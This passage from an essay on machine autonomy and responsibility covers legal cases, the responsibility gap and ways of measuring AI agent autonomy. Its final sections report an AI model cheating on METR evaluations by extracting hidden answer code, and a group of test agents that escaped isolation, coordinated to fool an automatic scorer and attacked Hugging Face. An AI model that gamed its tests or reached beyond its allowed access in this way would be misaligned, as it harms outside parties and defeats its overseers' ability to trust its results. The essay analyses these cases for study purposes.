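Even if the writer is right that agency is relative to the observer's ignorance, the argument from operator ignorance still fails. The trading program would be an agent relative to an operator who didn't understand it but not relative to the engineer who did, so nobody could call it an independent agent without qualification. Operators could also turn their programs into agents by not learning how they work. And the operator herself would be an automaton to a good enough predictor, so the argument would lose the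 contrast it needs between her choices and the program's.

Another commenter was relieved that a thing's moral status doesn't depend on a property he could attribute to it only out of ignorance. For example, a nurse who learns to predict a patient's outbursts may handle them better, but still needs the patient's consent for treatment.

### What the operator's ignorance does change

Ignorance greatly limits what operators can do. For example, a supervisor can step in only if she notices that something has gone wrong, which requires some idea of what the system should do. She doesn't have to know the exact output. An operator who knows that two companies have tied on the program's criteria can't predict which one it will buy, but she can stop it if it tries to buy a third. An operator who doesn't know the criteria has no reason to object to any purchase.

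Correcting a system is also harder when the operator can't find out how it produced an output. If the trading program recorded its seed and its market data, an engineer can replay the run that went wrong, change the code and see whether the fault disappears. If it used a beam splitter and nobody recorded the result, she can't reproduce the run except by luck. With a trained neural network, she may be able to replay the fault and still not know which weights to change. She can retrain and retest the network, but retraining may also change behaviour she didn't test.

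The operator's knowledge also limits what she can vouch for. The colleague with the seed can promise a client that the program will buy a particular company. The operator can promise only that it will buy one of the two best, and she can't honestly promise even that if she doesn't know the criteria. People can sometimes vouch for a system without understanding how it works inside. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Employers similarly vouch for couriers from experience. But experience is a less reliable basis for a promise when conditions change, which is a serious limitation for a machine that will meet unfamiliar ones.

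A machine's autonomy and its operator's ignorance often occur together because autonomy leads to ignorance. People use machines that need no help so that they can stop watching them, and then they no longer know what inputs the machines have received. The owners of the watering robot don't know which garden it is in because they bought it so that they wouldn't have to think about the gardens. Their ignorance is some evidence that the robot runs without help, but they would know just as little if a neighbour had borrowed it and were steering it by remote control.

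Operators can reduce much of this ignorance. The trading company could make its program log the seed and the tied companies before each purchase. The operator could then check any decision before or after the program carried it out, and the program would still buy the same shares.

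## Who answers for outputs the operator did not foresee?

Suppose the trading company kept no log, and its program loses a client's savings on shares that nobody at the company expected it to buy. That ignorance might excuse the company, but it doesn't make the program an agent, so there might be nobody who has to answer for the loss.

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is the best-known argument that learning machines put us in this position. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

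1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The makers and operators of machines that learn while they run cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, so they lack that control.
3. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for what the machines do.
4. Nobody else had enough control either, so nobody is responsible.

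Matthias thinks the operating manual settles who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

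No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adjusts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that caused the delay, because the system had changed its own settings after installation. Inspecting a neural network wouldn't have revealed the rule, because the network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. Because the system learns by trial and error in the building where it works, mistakes are part of how it improves. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

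### Foreseeing an error without foreseeing which

Matthias may be right that nobody could have predicted this particular delay. But if trial and error makes mistakes unavoidable, anyone who installs the system can predict that there will be some. Suppose the tower's lifts make 2 million trips a year and badly delay one trip in 100,000. The owner should expect 20 bad delays a year, though she can't predict who will be affected. If the delays are independent, the chance of a year without any is about e⁻²⁰, or 1 in 500 million.

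Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind and dismisses it in a footnote, because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. It doesn't, but people are often responsible for risks they can't rule out. A haulage firm can't predict which of its lorries will crash, yet it has to answer for sending them out with worn brakes. Similarly, the owner of the tower has to answer for whether the lifts were worth 20 bad delays a year, and whether she gave stranded people a way to call for help.

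In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but he calls this a different point. It does differ from being responsible for one particular delay, but it may be all the executive needs. He wants somebody to answer for his loss, and doesn't care whether the fault lay in one of the lift's decisions or in the decision to install it.

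This reply doesn't cover every case. A hospital might test a diagnostic program thoroughly, warn patients about its error rate, and still give one of them a false diagnosis of cancer. If using the program was reasonable, it is hard to find anyone to blame. But Matthias accepts that this also happens without learning machines. In one of his examples, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with a long radio delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He thinks nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost. Learning machines could make such accidents much more common, which would be a serious problem, though not a new kind.

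Liability also doesn't require blame. Under strict liability, which many legal systems apply to activities such as keeping dangerous animals, a person has to pay for the harm she causes even if she took every reasonable care. A legislature could make the hospital strictly liable without claiming that anyone there did wrong.

Even where there is a real responsibility gap, the machine isn't responsible. When Matthias writes that some errors "must be attributed to the machine itself", he is describing where the behaviour came from, and he notes elsewhere that the gap concerns human responsibility. By his own standard, a responsible machine would have to know the relevant facts and choose freely among alternatives. A machine can be unpredictable without having either ability, as the sandstorm was.

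### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law had to deal with operator ignorance early because a contract normally requires people to agree, and businesses wanted their computers to trade with each other unattended. In the United States, the main answer is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states to enact. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

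Under Section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts this rule in the same words. In one of the drafters' examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts and a supplier's computer confirms the order, without anyone at either firm knowing about it. The drafters explain that the necessary intention exists because both firms intended to trade this way when they set up and used the machines.

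Under the Act, an electronic agent acts without human intervention but does not answer for its acts, although people tend to combine the two ideas in "independent agent". The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses "independently", meaning without an individual reviewing or acting on what it does. In the comments, the drafters call the same program a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and add that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

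The same comment says that AI might one day produce electronic agents that learn from experience, rewrite their own instructions and so act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition to recognise these new abilities. The drafters didn't say what should follow from that. Section 14 contains no exception for programs whose orders surprise their users.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals directly with such programs. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted it in 2024 and published it with a guide, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. It covers both deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and systems that don't.

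- **Article 7** concerns whose action an output is. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone doesn't change this.
- **Article 8**, which countries may leave out, concerns actions that the user could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.
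- **Article 10** prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise.

The "user" in Article 7 isn't always the operator, since a business may trade through a platform that another company runs. UNCITRAL suggests looking at factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't have to know about the system's individual operations. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), proposes standard terms for businesses in this area, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted it.

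An invented example shows how Article 8 treats ignorance. A café's program, which has always ordered 40 litres of milk a week, orders 4,000, and the café could not reasonably have expected this. A local dairy that has served the café for years ought to realise that something is wrong, so it can't hold the café to the order. A wholesaler that often sells 4,000 litres to strangers may have no reason to suspect anything, in which case the café has to rely on whatever other defences contract law gives it. The café's ignorance therefore helps it only when the supplier should have realised that the café did not expect the order, and even then the program is not liable for the milk.

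Article 7 also leaves it to other law to decide what the café has to pay once an order is treated as the café's action. UNCITRAL keeps attribution separate from liability throughout, whereas Matthias concludes that no one is responsible or liable for an output that was unpredictable.

### What did the programmer know?

Legal rules that depend on what a party knew are hard to apply when a program made the deal. A leading case on this problem is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on its platform, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

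Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that the contracts were therefore invalid. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew this. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party only should have known, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. But neither side knew about these trades or their prices until afterwards, so it isn't obvious how one side could have known about the other's mistake when the contracts were made.

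The court thought judges could adapt the existing law. It didn't conclude that the programs had made the contracts for themselves, or that there were no contracts. It drew a comparison with a 2007 English case about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had agreed to use the software on terms they set, so they were bound even while unaware of the policies. The court also mentioned a 1971 case about a car park's ticket machine, where the owner made the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. People were therefore bound by transactions they didn't know about long before learning machines.

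To decide what B2C2 knew, the Court of Appeal looked to the person who had programmed its algorithm. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed, whereas the trial court had considered only the time of writing. The Court of Appeal found that the requirements weren't met. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the judges upheld Quoine's liability.

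The test suits a deterministic program, because the programmer's choices fix how it will respond to every market price. If B2C2 had used a trained neural network, it would be less clear whose knowledge mattered. The people who trained it might have known very little about the prices it would offer, and the people who ran it even less. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule that would determine a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges. So an operator's ignorance can still make it uncertain whether a contract is valid, though the uncertainty is about what the people knew rather than whether the program was a party.

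### When the output causes harm

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested he could apply for the lower fare after booking, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. He booked, and airline staff later told him that Air Canada didn't allow this.

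Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, told people. The tribunal member took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

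The case is weaker evidence than people often suggest that AI systems can't answer for themselves. The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's defence as a claim that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the airline had put it more vaguely. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, observes that apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore didn't need to consider whether a more autonomous system would be different.

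The decision also leaves part of Matthias's problem unsolved, because it rests on the airline's own negligence. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, Moffatt received $650.88 because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot carefully might not have been negligent, and a customer it still misled would then have needed another legal ground, such as a contract or a consumer protection rule.

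California has since dealt with the separate-entity defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability.

Under the statute, a company can therefore still argue that no careful company could have foreseen the output, if the claim depends on foreseeability. That defence concerns how well the company behaved given what it could have known. But California no longer lets a company argue that it isn't responsible because the machine acted by itself, however autonomous the machine is.

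### A picture with no author

Copyright is a useful test because a lack of control over an output can break a person's legal connection to it. In the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that with the tools then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the result. Someone who types "a cat reading a newspaper" has supplied an idea, but the system determines the shape of the cat, the angle of the light and nearly everything else that copyright protects. The same prompt can produce a different picture next time.

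US courts have also refused to treat the machine as the author when the user is not. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its only author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. A picture produced by prompts alone therefore has no author in US law, and nobody owns a copyright in it. Users can still claim copyright in whatever they add themselves, for example by arranging or altering the pictures.

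The Copyright Office also distinguished control from prediction. Jackson Pollock couldn't foresee where every drop of paint would land, but he was still the author of his paintings because he chose the colours and the layers and moved his own arm. Someone who ran an image generator many times might learn to predict its style quite well, but that wouldn't give them control over how the cat looked.

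A user can also be responsible for a picture she didn't author. If the generator produces an unflattering likeness of a neighbour and she publishes it with a false accusation, the neighbour can sue her whether or not she owns the copyright. She is responsible because she published it, whereas authorship depends on who made the creative choices. UNCITRAL similarly notes that intellectual property law also links a machine's output to people, but sometimes considers creativity or ingenuity, which are irrelevant to deciding whose action a contract offer was. The fact that she isn't the author therefore doesn't show that she isn't responsible, or that something else is.

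### Whom do people blame?

Law doesn't have to follow common opinion, but juries and legislators share many of the public's habits of judgment. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system. British and American adults recruited online read short stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

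Their second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In one story, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks. In another, the user asks it only to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the third, the AI decides for itself to seek power, and then hacks the banks to pay for it. Each participant read one story. These are the average ratings:

| What the AI chose | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
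|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The ratings reversed once the AI chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Luck and colleagues, who define autonomy as the ability to generate goals, would presumably have expected the larger change when the AI also chose the goal. The participants seem to have cared more about who decided to rob a bank than about who set the goal of getting rich.

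Autonomy may not explain the reversal, though, because the stories also differ in what the user intended. She is a criminal in the first and innocent in the others, so people had a good reason, unrelated to the AI, to blame her less in those. Carro and Lagnado mention both intention and autonomy in explaining their results. The figures also need a little caution, because the paper reports recruiting 159 people but its three groups add up to 162.

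Another experiment, with 160 recruits, swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, participants rated the person above 90 for both causality and blame, and the AI below 30. When the AI told the person to hack banks and the person obeyed, participants still rated the person as the greater cause. Participants in the original version, where a person gave that order and an AI obeyed, had also rated the person higher. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an obedient AI as having little choice, while a human, like the courier with the sedatives, can refuse.

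Another version of the experiment added the company that developed the AI, which had either ignored a safety test or failed to run one. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the disaster, and their ratings of the user fell while those of the AI hardly changed. This bears directly on the responsibility gap, because people who thought the AI had caused the disaster did not excuse its developer. The paper's statistical summary for this experiment appears to describe a different one, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the details.

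The last experiment is the most worrying for anyone who would let such judgements guide the law. Carro and Lagnado told a new group the story in which the AI chooses the means, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Although the user's actions were the same as before, her average causality rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0 and her average blame rating from 49.7 to 28.2. Operators could therefore seem less responsible merely because someone describes their software in more detail.

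All of these ratings come from brief stories about one crime, and the questions may have affected the answers. Someone who has to rate an AI's blame from 0 to 100 may choose a high number to mean that something went badly wrong with it, without believing that it deserves punishment. The experiments are evidence of how readily people describe an AI as a cause, but they don't establish that an AI can answer for anything.

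### Should a machine be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, so the lack of a mind doesn't rule a machine out. Legislatures could include AI systems if that were useful. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term possibility, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

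The best argument for making the machine a legal person is that it could help victims. A harmful output may involve a developer, a company that adapted the model, an operator and a user, each of whom blames the others. Carro and Lagnado note that legal scholars already expect that it will be very hard to prove who caused what. If the machine were a legal person with its own money, a victim could sue it and collect without first working out which person or company was at fault. This would also cover the case of the careful hospital, where perhaps nobody was at fault.

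But someone has to provide the money. If the law could require the operator to pay into a fund for the machine, it could require her to buy insurance instead, and the victim would be just as well off. Many countries require drivers to insure their cars without treating the cars as legal persons. Compulsory insurance or strict liability would close the financial gap with a much smaller change to the law.

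Giving a robot legal personality could also leave victims worse off. Suppose a delivery company puts £100,000 into a robot's account, and the robot causes £2 million of damage. If the robot alone is liable, the victims lose £1.9 million, even if the company earned far more than that from its deliveries. People already use companies to limit their losses, but a company acts through directors and employees, whom courts can sometimes hold liable as well. A legislature could make the operator pay whatever the robot couldn't, but then the robot's legal personality would make very little difference.

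It is also hard to see what punishing the robot would achieve. A fine deters a company because the people who run it want to keep the money. It would deter a robot only if the robot cared about its balance, and designers who could make it care about that could instead make it care about avoiding harm, without giving it a bank account. Supporters of legal personality can reasonably reply that compensation matters more than punishment, but then they must again show why legal personality is better than insurance.

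Official bodies have been cautious. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and attributes their output to people or organisations. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, raised legal personality for AI in a 2025 discussion paper as an option that might one day deserve attention, but did not recommend it.

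If a legislature created electronic persons, we could learn little about their autonomy from their legal status. A legislature could make a thermostat a legal person, give it an account and let people sue it when their house is cold. The thermostat would then be legally answerable separately from its owner, but it would still switch the heating on at 20 degrees because she had set it to do so.

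## What do the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 show?

Whatever a machine's legal status, people have to test it or watch it work to learn how autonomous it is, and they have recently done both with AI agents, a new kind of software. The term now commonly refers to a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that developers have connected to tools for running code, browsing the web or sending messages. A user types a request, and the agent may take hundreds of steps before it stops.

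The companies that build these agents define them differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them by the model's control over its own processes and tools. OpenAI's definition is about reaching the user's goal and Anthropic's is about choosing the means, but neither requires an agent to have goals of its own.

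### Two scales for AI agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to AI agents in general. The scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 4, a system performs all tasks by itself in certain circumstances, and people oversee it in others. At level 5, it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

Level 4 describes autonomy relative to a goal, but someone still has to specify the conditions under which it holds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Waymo's driverless cars at this level because the cars handle traffic alone but may request human help in unusual cases. They put AlphaGo at level 3 because people had to start and end its games and deal with technical faults, even though it played Go better than any human.

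Level 5 drops the conditions, so it looks more like an absolute property. But "all tasks" could mean all the tasks in a system's job, in which case a program that prints prime numbers with nobody watching would qualify. If it means every task anyone might assign, no person or machine would qualify. "Without oversight" also depends on what people do, so an agent could lose its level 5 rating because its owner began to watch it, even if she never had to step in.

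Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure the complexity of an agent's goals on a separate scale. At the top of that scale, an agent can generate its own goals without limit. Their measure of autonomy therefore excludes goal generation, which is what Luck and d'Inverno call autonomy. A robot with one assigned job could have the highest autonomy and nearly the lowest goal complexity.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role:

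1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. (Feng and colleagues use "operator" for this role, not for whoever runs the system.)
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for advice.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission.
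5. **Observer:** the user can watch, and can stop everything with an emergency switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

To show that the levels don't depend on ability, the paper describes one agent with the same model and tools at all five levels. A user asks it to help her understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. At level 1, she plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. The agent could be equally capable in both cases, so the scale mainly measures self-directedness.

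Feng and colleagues' scale defines autonomy relative to the user, who may be another AI. The user keeps an off-switch even at the highest level, so a level 5 agent doesn't meet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's requirement of no control. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would apply the relative view in practice. Each would state the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment, and would lapse if the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment.

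One proposed way to find an agent's level of autonomy is to have it attempt a set of tasks alone, then give it more and more help until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks alone, 85 per cent if a user approves its actions, and 95 per cent if the user also gives advice. The agent is at level 5 if the threshold is 60 per cent, level 4 if it is 80 per cent, and level 3 if it is 90 per cent.

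This test doesn't quite match their definition, which concerns how much the developer lets the agent do alone. The test also depends on how much the agent is able to do alone. An agent that can't accept help and completes only half its tasks is at level 5 by design, yet it would fail a 60 per cent threshold at every level.

### A third meaning of "fully autonomous"

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control passes from people to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model decides which developer-written functions to run, when and how. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk the more control they give up, and that such an agent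 could override human control altogether.

| Top level according to | What it requires | Control people keep | Does it require goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Performing all tasks without oversight or control | None | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Working without user involvement | An emergency off-switch | No |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running code beyond predefined constraints | Possibly none | No |

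Mitchell and colleagues define the phrase independently of the task, so an agent that escaped its constraints to alphabetize a list would qualify. But this kind of autonomy isn't absolute in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, because the agent's goal can still come from someone else. The short program that Mitchell and colleagues use to illustrate their top level starts with a user's request.

Their proposal also depends heavily on the words "beyond predefined constraints". Many coding agents now routinely write and run code. By this definition, an agent isn't fully autonomous if it can do so only in a sealed environment or only after a person approves each command. So, on their view, whether a particular agent should exist depends on how well its constraints hold.

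### Five hours, half an hour or two minutes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has made the best-known attempt to measure what agents can do alone. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a given success rate.

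On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 289 minutes, the 80 per cent figure implies that b is about 0.58. We can then work out the horizon for someone who needs the agent to succeed 95 per cent of the time:

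- the curve reaches 0.95 when (t / 289)^0.58 = 1/19;
- so t is just under 2 minutes.

The last figure is an extrapolation, and the curve may not hold for such short tasks. Still, a researcher who can discard failed attempts and a bank that can't tolerate many failures could give very different but correct descriptions of the same model's autonomy.

A five-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to do it. People often misread it as the time a model can run unattended, but the model might finish the task in ten minutes, or spend a day on it and fail.

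An agent's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. In 2025, METR compared horizons across several domains and found that they differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The best models then had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and coding, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Models have improved since, so the gap is now more informative than the values themselves.

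### When cheating counts as success

A result from June 2026 depends even more on scoring. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

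| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Leaving out the cheating isn't neutral either, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

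The three rows describe the goal differently. If the goal was to produce output that passes the test, the model achieved it efficiently by cheating, but if the goal was to solve the problem within the rules, the model failed. Antsaklis defines a system as autonomous if it achieves its goals without outside intervention, so we can't apply this definition until we decide whether the rules are part of the goal. People usually leave this unsaid when they give a task to a colleague, who knows that they don't want copied answers.

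METR adds that both the wording of the instructions and the model's own tendencies can affect how often it cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon from a test that described the goal more carefully. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post before publication, but reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### How long people let agents run

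A time horizon is measured in a test, where nobody interrupts the model and its mistakes don't matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at actual use, mainly of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures how long each "turn" lasted, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

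Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model has shorter turns, even though it needs no more help. The measure also doesn't distinguish turns that end because the work is done from turns that end because the agent is stuck.

The longest turns lengthened fairly smoothly, with no sharp jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that users were growing more willing to leave the agent alone and giving it more ambitious tasks. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". NASA's early Mars rovers could also do more by themselves than the engineers allowed.

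Anthropic's figures give some support to this claim. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the short median turn is weak evidence that users are holding the agent back, since most of them may be asking for small jobs. Anthropic also warns against comparing its longest turns directly with METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because turn length measures running time and METR's figure measures task difficulty.

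New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed about 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for problems. Their agents therefore had more autonomy when measured by approvals but less when measured by interruptions.

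The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, most commonly to offer the user a choice between approaches. Asking makes an agent less self-directed, but one that asks when it needs a decision from someone else may be more useful than one that never asks.

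Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million individual actions by other companies' agents for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A highly autonomous action can therefore be routine. Claude judged the actions out of context, though, and Anthropic often couldn't see whether a person reviewed the results afterwards.

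### A goal nobody specified

All of these measurements start from an assigned task. In July 2026, a large group of agents put most of their effort into something other than the task they were assigned. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was told to break into a program using one particular weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

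OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

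METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use couldn't get them the answer. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible for this reason. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by a forbidden method, but they expected the scorer to check the method. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks.

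Under Antsaklis's definition, an agent with an impossible task had no autonomy with respect to that task, since nothing it did could have achieved the goal. The group had considerable autonomy with respect to getting into Hugging Face's systems. The definition applies to any goal an observer names, including one that no person specified. It can therefore be used to measure how capable the group was, but not to show that nobody had asked it to get into those systems. A test report that covered only assigned goals would have listed many of these agents as failures.

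Scales based on design have a different problem. OpenAI designed the test so that the agents would work alone within limits, and that design didn't change on the day of the attack, so Feng and colleagues' definition would give the agents the same level as the day before. By Mitchell and colleagues' definition, the agents came much closer to full autonomy once they were running code outside OpenAI's limits, although nobody had built them to do that.

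The agents also depended more on each other than on people. A few coordinated the rest, and in a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. METR thinks the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Whether those assignments count as outside help depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, as with the delivery robot and its support centre.

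### Subgoals, or goals of their own?

On one reading, the attack was a chain of subgoals, each a means to the one before:

1. get a passing score;
2. to do that, fool the scorer;
3. to do that, find out how it works;
4. to do that, look at records of other test runs;
5. to do that, break into the company that might hold them.

An agent could take every step without caring about Hugging Face, just as the greenhouse robot can drive to its charger without caring about electricity. Some of METR's findings fit this well. One coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and it appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection. This is only suggestive, because the record ends soon afterwards and the coordinator may have run out of computing budget.

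However, the chain doesn't start from the goal that OpenAI specified. OpenAI asked for a break-in by one permitted route, and fooling the scorer doesn't achieve that. At some point, getting a passing score replaced the assigned task as the goal. This may be because developers train such models on automatically scored tasks, which could have made the score matter more than the instructions. If so, the goal at the start of the chain came from the developers, even though none of them chose it or wrote it down.

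On the other reading, the agents had ends of their own, and the best evidence is how they treated each other. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to give the group information. An agent that gives up its own score to help another isn't pursuing that score. METR also mentions a general inclination to help "peers".

There are other explanations for this too. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The coordinators also often recruited agents that were nearly out of budget, or that thought they could no longer pass, so these agents had little to lose by helping.

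A trained inclination to help would count as an agent's "own" under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but not under a stricter one, even if the designer supplied the inclination by accident.

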